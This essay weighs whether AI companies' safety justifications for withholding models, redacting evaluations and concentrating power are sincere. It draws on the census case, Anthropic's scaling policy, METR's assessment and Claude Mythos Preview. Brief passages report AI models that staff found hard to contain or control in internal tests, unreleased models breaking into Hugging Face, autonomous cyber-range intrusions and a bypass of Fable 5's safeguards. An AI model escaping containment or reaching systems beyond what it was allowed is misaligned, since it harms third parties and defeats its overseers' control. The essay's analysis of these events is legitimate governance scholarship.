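The ruling also protects officials against loose accusations. A court can't reject a stated reason merely because the official also had unstated ones, since politics influences most policies. It needs a strong showing of bad faith before it investigates what an official was thinking. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in dissent that the evidence against Ross fell far short. He warned that political opponents can easily accuse anyone of pretext, and argued that a court could find pretext only if the stated reason had played no part in the decision.

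People judging an AI company can ask the same questions as the Court. When did the reason first appear? Did the company try other reasons before this one? Was it interested in other ways of achieving its stated goal? They will usually have much less evidence than the Court, because the parties in the census case had agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal material to the record, so they should be less confident than the Court was. But they don't owe a company the benefit of the doubt that American judges give to officials. Thomas traced that practice to respect for another branch of government whose officers swear an oath to the Constitution.

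### When power produces its own acceptance

A company might reply that legislators, experts and customers accept its safety reasons, but their acceptance may not support its case. In *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), the philosopher Bernard Williams set out what he called the *critical theory principle*, under which people's acceptance of a justification doesn't count if the power being justified produced that acceptance. For example, if a king's own priests taught his subjects to believe in his right to rule, their belief doesn't establish that right.

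The principle removes one piece of evidence that the king has a right to rule, but it doesn't prove that he has no such right. It can also be hard to apply, because power shapes many sound beliefs. Children learn arithmetic in state schools, for example, and that is no reason to doubt it. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Williams suggested asking whether people would keep a belief if they understood how they had come to hold it. Pupils who learn how their school taught them arithmetic can still check the sums. Once subjects find out that the king pays the priests, they may have no other grounds for believing in his right to rule.

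Williams was thinking of coercive power, mainly that of states, but AI companies have an unusual way to produce acceptance because many people now ask chatbots to explain public questions. If a company trained its chatbot to describe the company's control of AI as necessary, and users came to agree, their agreement would not count in favor of that control. An auditor could look for such training by asking the chatbot the same questions about its maker and about a rival.

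When experts who vouch for a company depend on it for money or data, the company has partly created that support itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, excludes outside reviewers who have a financial interest in the company and calls for reviewers with an incentive to be candid. As an example, it rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. That test is weak, since a team that got nine-tenths of its income from AI companies would pass it.

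### The charge of regulatory capture

*Regulatory capture* happens when an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it and uses them for its own benefit, for instance to keep competitors out. In October 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, said that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they didn't want to compete with open-source AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture. Hassabis disagreed. Altman had said in May 2023 that rules should apply only above a threshold of capability and should exempt start-ups and open-source models below it.

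David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, revived the charge in October 2025. He accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that were hurting start-ups. Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. He also pointed out that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, spared companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had given up a lot of money by refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies. The following month LeCun dismissed Anthropic's account of a largely automated hacking campaign as an attempt to scare people into regulating open models out of existence.

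The economist Bruce Yandle described a similar situation in 1983. Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported the same laws because they made more money when the shops were shut. The bootleggers' profits don't show that the Baptists were wrong, and an AI company can sincerely support a rule for safety reasons while also profiting from it. The critics have interests too. Meta was giving away its model weights when LeCun made his accusation, and Sacks is a technology investor, but neither fact shows that their criticism is wrong.

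The companies do better than Ross on the question of timing from the census case. He settled on voting rights as his reason only after he had decided what he wanted. Altman wrote about the dangers of AI in 2015, before OpenAI existed, and Amodei co-wrote a paper on AI accidents in 2016, while he worked at Google. They held these fears before they had a market to protect, so the fears are probably sincere.

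That doesn't make every rule they support a safety measure. The exemption in SB 53 doesn't fit well with a plan to crush start-ups, but a law with such an exemption can still favour the largest companies. If complying costs $10 million a year, that is 2% of revenue for a company just above the threshold but 0.1% for one with revenue of $10 billion.

More recently, safety advocates have criticized Anthropic's leaked draft bill as too weak. This fits badly with Sacks's theory, since a company that wanted to burden its rivals with regulation would ask for more of it. It fits better with the simpler suspicion that Anthropic, like most companies, prefers rules that leave it free to act.

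An industry can also capture a regulator by hiring the people who advise it. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the British minister for AI to object to Anthropic's appointment of Matt Clifford to a global lobbying role (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Clifford had been the prime minister's AI adviser and planned to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it on AI. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked how the government would stop commercially valuable information from reaching the company. A conflict of interest doesn't prove that anyone has misused a position, but Clifford and Anthropic could have avoided this one if he had left ARIA first.

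### Promises to pause

In 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. PC Gamer quotes its central promise, that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fall behind. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, explains that even this version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor being close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any developer that was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

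Other companies added similar conditions in 2025. In February Google DeepMind described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and said whether it adopted them might depend on what other companies did. In April OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to publicly acknowledge any such change, and to make it only if the overall risk of severe harm did not rise meaningfully.

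In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high either. It cited an "anti-regulatory political climate" and said that a company might be unable to meet the strictest security standards alone. In a statement reported by Firstpost, it also mentioned "heightened competition".

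In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments worthless. Anthropic seems to have dropped a precaution because it was about to become burdensome, but this is poor evidence of a pretext, because the company openly named competition as a reason. According to the current policy, the situation Anthropic fears, in which other developers press ahead with weak safeguards while a careful one pauses, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore changed the promise before it had to decide whether to keep it.

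The old promise also gave Anthropic a motive to find that no model had passed a threshold, because it did its own testing and would have to pay for costly safeguards or stop if one had. Williams and Freund conclude that honesty about what a company will do is better than a commitment it won't follow. They also say Anthropic's own reasoning implies that it should press harder for regulation that would bind everyone.

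They are probably right about the change itself, but Anthropic is more open to criticism for the period before it. Many people thought its promise to pause was binding, and Williams and Freund say the company failed to correct them, although it had written the exception into a footnote. For more than two years, Anthropic benefited from a reputation for a stronger commitment than it had made.

The July 2026 version of the policy still contains a narrower promise. If Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic believes it has lost its significant lead. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. The promise is only weak evidence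 of sincerity, because it never requires Anthropic to fall behind, and Anthropic itself judges whether it is ahead. Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining its next model is better evidence, because the company chose to give up time it could have used to compete.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR's November assessment of AI research at Anthropic is a harder case. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks studying employee surveys and the company's data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

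The estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and including other companies' models brings it down to 1.4. Readers would need to see the underlying evidence to choose between these figures, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had done so, and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a safety reason if a faster race is more dangerous, but a company that cared only about staying ahead would have made the same redactions, so the redactions alone should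 hardly change anyone's opinion of Anthropic's motives.

Anthropic's other behaviour is more informative. It let outsiders study its unpublished data and publish their criticism. In May METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found its conclusion inadequately supported, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and badly framed questions. Three months later Anthropic again gave METR extensive access, which a company with something to hide would be less likely to do.

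On the other hand, Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

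The difference matters because Anthropic's own policy defines a danger threshold partly by a doubling of the rate of progress. The public sentence matched the company's best guess but left out its doubt, so a reader could easily have thought the threshold was further away than it was. This counts somewhat against Anthropic's candour, but the public knows about it only because Anthropic showed METR the private version and did not stop METR from describing it.

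On November 27 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic in a letter for the unredacted version of the assessment. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), refused on December 4 in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She said the redacted information was both "highly commercially sensitive" and likely to speed up other developers, and she accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify.

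White's admission makes it harder to call the safety reason a pretext, since she stated the commercial motive alongside it. But it also raises the question of whether the company redacted more than safety requires. Some of the missing passages might help a careless rival build a powerful system sooner, while others might only embarrass Anthropic or reveal its costs. Safety justifies hiding only the first kind, and readers of the public version can't tell which passages those are. White also gave no date for publishing the missing passages, although research methods that are valuable today may be common knowledge in a year.

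Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter of the same title. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to his committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by December 11. His committee doesn't build AI, so neither the safety reason nor the commercial one applies to it unless somebody leaks the report.

Anthropic could honestly answer that politicians are more likely than METR to leak, and that other parliaments would soon ask for the same access. But it could reduce those risks by letting a few members read the report under supervision, or by allowing METR to tell the members which redactions hide something important about safety. The Justice Department lost credibility in the census case when it wouldn't discuss other ways of getting what it said it needed. Refusing Byrne without proposing any alternative would be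 much better evidence than the redactions that Anthropic is protecting more than safety.

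## Two cases judged step by step

A company can honestly fear a danger and still hold more power than the danger justifies, so each decision has to be tested against every question on the list. The first case is withholding models and methods that attackers could use. The second is a proposal to merge the leading companies' work into one project run by the United States and its allies.

### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

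On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not release to the public. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, nearly all without human help. They included flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years.

Anthropic gave the model to organisations that could repair software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

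Anthropic picked these organisations itself, saying that their systems make up a very large part of what attackers around the world can reach. It did not explain how it chose between similar candidates.

On the day of the announcement, Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* called early access for the largest software vendors sensible, but objected that a private company was deciding alone which critical infrastructure to defend first. Medical devices, factory controls and regional banks would have to wait, and an attacker who knew one of those fields could use such a model to find flaws that Anthropic's engineers wouldn't know to look for. The article asked for independent audits, access for outside specialists and figures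 on the model's false alarms.

### Would attackers have had it anyway?

Withholding a model prevents attacks only if attackers can't get an equally good one elsewhere. In April they probably couldn't. The UK government's AI Security Institute, AISI, tested Mythos Preview on a simulated attack against a small, weakly defended company network. It was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

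However, according to Schneier on Security, the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper public models. Reproducing a published flaw is easier than finding a new one, though, and AISI's test required a complete attack.

By December the danger was much clearer. AISI had built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. At that price, an attacker with $10,000 could make about 60 attempts.

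AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result therefore overstates what an ordinary customer could do to a well-run company. It is a better guide to what people who can use the models without safeguards could do, mainly the developer's own staff and anyone who steals the weights.

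Four days later Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed another danger. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they wrote that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics. The companies had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are keeping their methods and the exact dates of discovery secret.

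Withholding passes this step for now. None of these tools is known to threaten a catastrophe on Bostrom's scale, but theft and sabotage violate people's rights, so anyone has a reason to prevent them. But a smaller danger justifies less power, and for less time. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind on hacking, people could download an equivalent of Mythos Preview from about November 2026, and withholding that particular model would then achieve little. Safeguards that skilled attackers couldn't get around would also change the verdict, because the company could then release the model with its dangerous skills blocked.

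### Would someone worse have held it?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it also justified restricting the model by saying that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI. This adds little to the case. Refusing a hospital access to the model doesn't stop a rival from building a similar one, and OpenAI announced its own restricted model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, at about the same time.

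The argument works better for the cryptographic research. The joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If a hostile state would otherwise find the weaknesses first, everyone has a reason to want someone else to look for them, but that doesn't settle who should control the results.

The companies therefore have to justify withholding general access to Mythos Preview on the grounds that doing so prevents attacks. The worse-concentration argument would be stronger if there were evidence that general access would help a hostile state build its own model, for example by training on Mythos Preview's answers.

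### Sole possession or shared access

Withholding a dangerous model stops outsiders from using it against one another, but it can leave its makers as the only people with that power. If only one company has a model that can break into a hardened network for $168, outsiders can't use it to find their own weak points, and they may not know what the company's staff could do to them.

Under the comparative condition, sole possession has to do better than any clearly less unequal arrangement. Suppose a company shares a model with *k* outside organisations, and each has an independent chance *q* of letting an attacker use it. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. With invented values of *q*, the results are:

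| Outside organisations | *q* = 0.1% | *q* = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 22.2% |
| 120 | 11.3% | 45.2% |

Giving one government evaluator access adds very little risk, and the public gains someone outside the company who knows what the model can do. Giving fifty defenders access adds more risk, but they also repair the flaws that an attacker would use. The company can close a misused account, which makes leaked access less serious than stolen weights. On this comparison, Anthropic was right to share Mythos Preview.

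Anthropic's decision to choose the recipients alone is harder to defend. An independent panel with a published rule could have kept the model just as secret, chosen organisations by their exposure to attack and heard appeals from those it refused. Anthropic wrote that an independent body might be the ideal home for this work in the medium term. No such body existed in April and there was little time to create one, so Anthropic could reasonably act without one, but that justification weakens every month. In October Anthropic let qualifying security professionals apply for three tiers of access, which is closer to a rule, although the company still decides who qualifies.

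A government would not necessarily choose better. In mid-April the Trump administration was seeking wider access to Mythos Preview for itself, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reported. By the end of the month it opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to 120 companies, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The reason given in the press was a shortage of computing power, which has nothing to do with danger. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The risk of a leak would have been a more respectable reason, since the table shows that it roughly doubles when access goes from 50 organisations to 120.

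Companies can also release a model to everyone with its dangerous skills blocked. In September OpenAI said it would release Astra broadly but at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This is less unequal than withholding the whole model, but it works only if the safeguards hold. On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with safeguards. Three days later Amazon told the White House about a way around them. The administration then barred all foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic had to withdraw both entirely. The recent clash over military uses of Claude led people to suspect a political motive, according to Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). Whatever the motive, the fact that the safeguards failed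 suggests that Anthropic was right not to rely on them in April.

The cryptographic methods are a better candidate for secrecy than Mythos Preview was, because defenders don't need them. A software company has to find a flaw before it can repair it, but a bank can switch to the post-quantum standards without knowing how anyone would break its old encryption. However, Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish their own switch only in the first half of 2027, and slower organisations may need much longer. Two companies found the weaknesses separately, so a third could too. If attackers learned the methods, continued secrecy about the algorithms would mostly hurt defenders, who wouldn't know which systems to replace first.

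Both actual decisions pass this step, though Anthropic's way of choosing partners passes only as an emergency measure. Keeping a dangerous model entirely to oneself fails, but it would be easier to defend if there were evidence that vetted partners and evaluators often leak.

### What the makers keep for themselves

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article published on November 24, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen sources described the debate and said the models had become hard, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. People at both companies were discussing whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal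 doesn't make it safe."

The spokesperson was right. Unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, so a company can endanger strangers without releasing anything. Internal use also gives a company advantages over everyone else. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. The proof harmed no one, but mathematicians elsewhere had no such model. If a model were as good at designing drugs or trading shares, its maker could get ahead of everyone in those fields while saying the model was too dangerous to share.

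The danger that justifies keeping the public away from a model is also a reason to limit what the company's staff do with it. Under least discretion, they could use it to repair software, prepare defences and learn how to control it, but they could not use it freely to build the next model, or to compete with customers who can't have it. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research follows this principle, but the wait is short. Some people in the debate that Mills describes would instead keep frontier models inside the top companies and let outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. The companies would then have a great deal of say over which drugs and proofs anyone looked for.

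Anthropic's restrictions on its customers target the danger more narrowly. When someone asked Fable 5 a risky question about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older model answered instead and the user got a notice. The older model also took over when someone seemed to be using the answers to train another model, but at first Anthropic didn't notify the user. A hidden restriction may be harder to evade, but people can't object to it if they don't know about it. After researchers protested, Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible within two days of the release.

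On the public evidence, the companies mostly pass this step when they restrict other people's access, but their own internal use fails it. The verdict on internal use would change if they published limits on it and an outside inspector could read the records and stop a dangerous run.

### Is safety the real reason?

Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* sympathises with cynics who see Anthropic's warnings as marketing, and points out that the company released Fable only two months after calling Mythos Preview too dangerous for the public. The timing is weak evidence of a pretext, because Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to offer models of Mythos Preview's class widely once it had better safeguards, and it believed that Fable had them.

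Anthropic's treatment of cryptography is more informative. In July it published attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the widely used AES cipher. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither attack affected any system in use. In December, when the weaknesses were in cryptography that people rely on, the company kept its methods secret. Both decisions are what we would expect if the company decided whether to publish based on the danger.

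The secrecy about dates is harder to explain. The dates wouldn't obviously help anyone break a code, but they would show how long the companies had known. They might also show which model made the discovery, and so how soon a rival could repeat it. A congressional committee could look at the dates in confidence and decide whether that is the real reason for keeping them secret.

It is also unclear whether commercial ties affected who got Mythos Preview. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, three of the launch partners, sell access to Claude through their cloud services. An impartial panel would probably have chosen them anyway, because so much of the world's software runs on their systems. A list of the organisations that asked for access and didn't get it would be much better evidence, especially if a good customer had got access ahead of a more exposed organisation with no commercial ties.

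The decision to withhold therefore looks sincere, and the choice of partners remains unproven either way.

### The verdict on withholding

Anthropic was justified in keeping Mythos Preview from the public in April, and both companies are justified in keeping their cryptographic methods secret for now. The power to withhold one tool for a few months, while people can still use many others, is moderate. It probably falls below Kolodny's higher threshold, so the lack of a vote does not by itself give people who go without the tool a complaint.

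A company that keeps a model it may be unable to contain has much greater power, because the people it endangers can't opt out. They would need a real say in what the company does with the model, and outside testing alone doesn't give them one. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, before OpenAI launched it, but published the results on December 1, about two weeks after the launch. AISI is a research organisation, not a regulator, so it could measure the danger but couldn't forbid the launch.

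The deciding principle in this case is least discretion. The companies have a good reason to keep dangerous tools from the public, but that reason doesn't justify using them however they like.

### One project for the West

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together. It would start with a pilot project, grow if the pilot went well, then absorb the remaining projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Members would get the advanced chips that frontier training requires. Belfield argues that such a project could be more legitimate, secure and peaceful, and less prone to misuse, than one run by a large technology company or a single state.

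If the partnership absorbed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's xAI, four independent projects would become one. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who also worked on *AI-Enabled Coups*, asked in 2024 whether the West should have a single project to build AGI. They thought the overall effect was very unclear, but tentatively judged that merging would be bad because it would concentrate power.

### Mistakes, theft and abuse

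A merger would lower the risk of mistakes but raise the risk of abuse. Suppose again that each developer has a 5% chance of a mistaken release. Let the chance of abuse be *A* with one project and *A*/4 with four. The merger lowers the sum of the two risks if:

0.05 + *A* < (1 − 0.95^4) + *A*/4

That holds when *A* is below about 18%. The limit changes with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Mistaken release, four projects | Mistaken release, one project | Merger helps if *A* is below |
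|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for each project | 18.5% | 5.0% | 18% |
| The merged project is more careful (2%) | 18.5% | 2.0% | 22% |
| A careless outsider remains (30%) | 43.0% | 33.5% | 13% |

The second row describes a merged project that takes more care because it has no Western rival to beat. In the third row, a careless developer elsewhere keeps working, so the merger prevents a smaller share of the danger. The percentages are illustrative, but a supporter of the merger must believe a lone project would be fairly unlikely to abuse its power.

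Theft is a better argument for merging. If each of four companies has a 10% chance of losing its weights to a spy, the chance that at least one does is 34%, and a single fortified site could easily be safer. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company could yet reliably stop criminal gangs or insiders from stealing a model. But governments could require better security at all four. If that cut each company's chance to 3%, the chance of at least one theft would fall to 11%, and a single site would need a lower risk than that while holding every company's secrets. Hadshar and Davidson thought merging could either improve or weaken security.

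The catastrophe argument for a merger is therefore unproven. A pilot that protected its models much better than the companies do would strengthen it, while evidence that the project's director could easily get around its internal rules would weaken it.

### Would the merger keep someone worse out?

Supporters of a single project may hope that pooling chips and researchers would keep the democracies ahead of China. It might, although competition has also helped drive the American companies forward. Hadshar and Davidson pointed out that a merger would end the race among Western developers but could intensify the one with China. Chinese officials might reasonably see a single project run by Washington and its allies as an attempt to dominate them.

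Belfield wants the project to be non-adversarial, but his sequence works against that because agreements with adversaries come last, after the partnership has taken in the remaining projects. By then China would have had years to respond to the partnership as a threat. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that fear each other's success more take fewer precautions, so this order could make both sides less careful. An early agreement with China, even a limited one on inspections, would be good evidence that the merger could avoid this. Without such an agreement, the worse-concentration argument doesn't support the merger.

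### The alternatives in the same paper

Belfield compares the partnership with projects led by large companies or individual states. The three other institutions his paper describes are, together, a stronger alternative to the partnership than either kind of project.

National regulators could assess a large training run before it began, and eventually refuse permission for it. Auditors could check data centres for secret training, for example by sending a cryptographic challenge to random chips and checking whether they responded in time. Regulators could also decide whether a company may release a model. An international agency would monitor the national systems, and countries without an approved system couldn't import advanced chips.

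Belfield presents these institutions as compatible with a partnership, but governments could adopt them and leave several developers in place. The more effective the regulation, the smaller the benefit of a merger. Suppose supervision halved every developer's chance of a mistaken release, to 2.5%. The chance that at least one of four supervised companies made such a release would be 9.6%, and the merger would help only if a lone project's chance of abuse were below about 10%, instead of 18%.

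Belfield expected frontier training to become too expensive for all but the richest companies and states, which might eventually force a merger. But after Anthropic's record share sale, the leading companies can evidently still pay. Both arrangements also depend on training needing enormous, visible data centres, and Belfield accepts that the case for either would be much weaker if better algorithms made such centres unnecessary.

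The single project fails the comparative condition on present evidence. It could pass later if supervised companies kept skipping tests to beat one another, or if spies kept stealing models from companies that met strict security standards. Belfield's pilot would be a sensible way to find out, as long as governments didn't close the separate companies before seeing the results.

### How far the project's power would reach

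The partnership would combine control over access, terms of use, risk and future research, and its members would also control who gets chips. Safety could justify a monopoly on the most dangerous training runs, but not on selling tax software, and it wouldn't justify cutting off a country's chips to win a trade dispute. A charter could limit the project to training that regulators judged too dangerous for separate companies, and let competing firms build products from the results. As an outline, the proposal doesn't fail this step, but it would need such limits to pass.

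Nobody can yet say whether safety would be a pretext, because no government has started the project. Belfield's sincerity wouldn't settle the question, since other people would run the project. Governments could give some evidence of their own sincerity by promising in advance to share medical advances with countries outside the partnership and by letting foreign inspectors check that the project wasn't building weapons. A government that refused both but demanded the best models for itself would look as though it wanted an advantage over other countries.

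### Who would have a say

A single project would have more power than any AI company has now, so it would almost certainly exceed Kolodny's higher threshold. The people under it would need equal influence over its decisions. Voters in the member countries could put pressure on it through their governments, but people elsewhere couldn't.

Today's companies do no better on this point. A project under elected governments might well improve on them, and to that extent Belfield has a good case. But elected governments could also supervise several companies. Voters would then have much the same say, and no single director would control all the most powerful systems.

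A merger is therefore not justified for now, because supervised companies compare better. A supporter could change that conclusion by showing that the project would prevent enough mistakes and thefts to outweigh the added risk of abuse. But nobody can reliably measure that risk, and a failed attempt to merge would be much easier to correct than a successful one that put the wrong person in charge.
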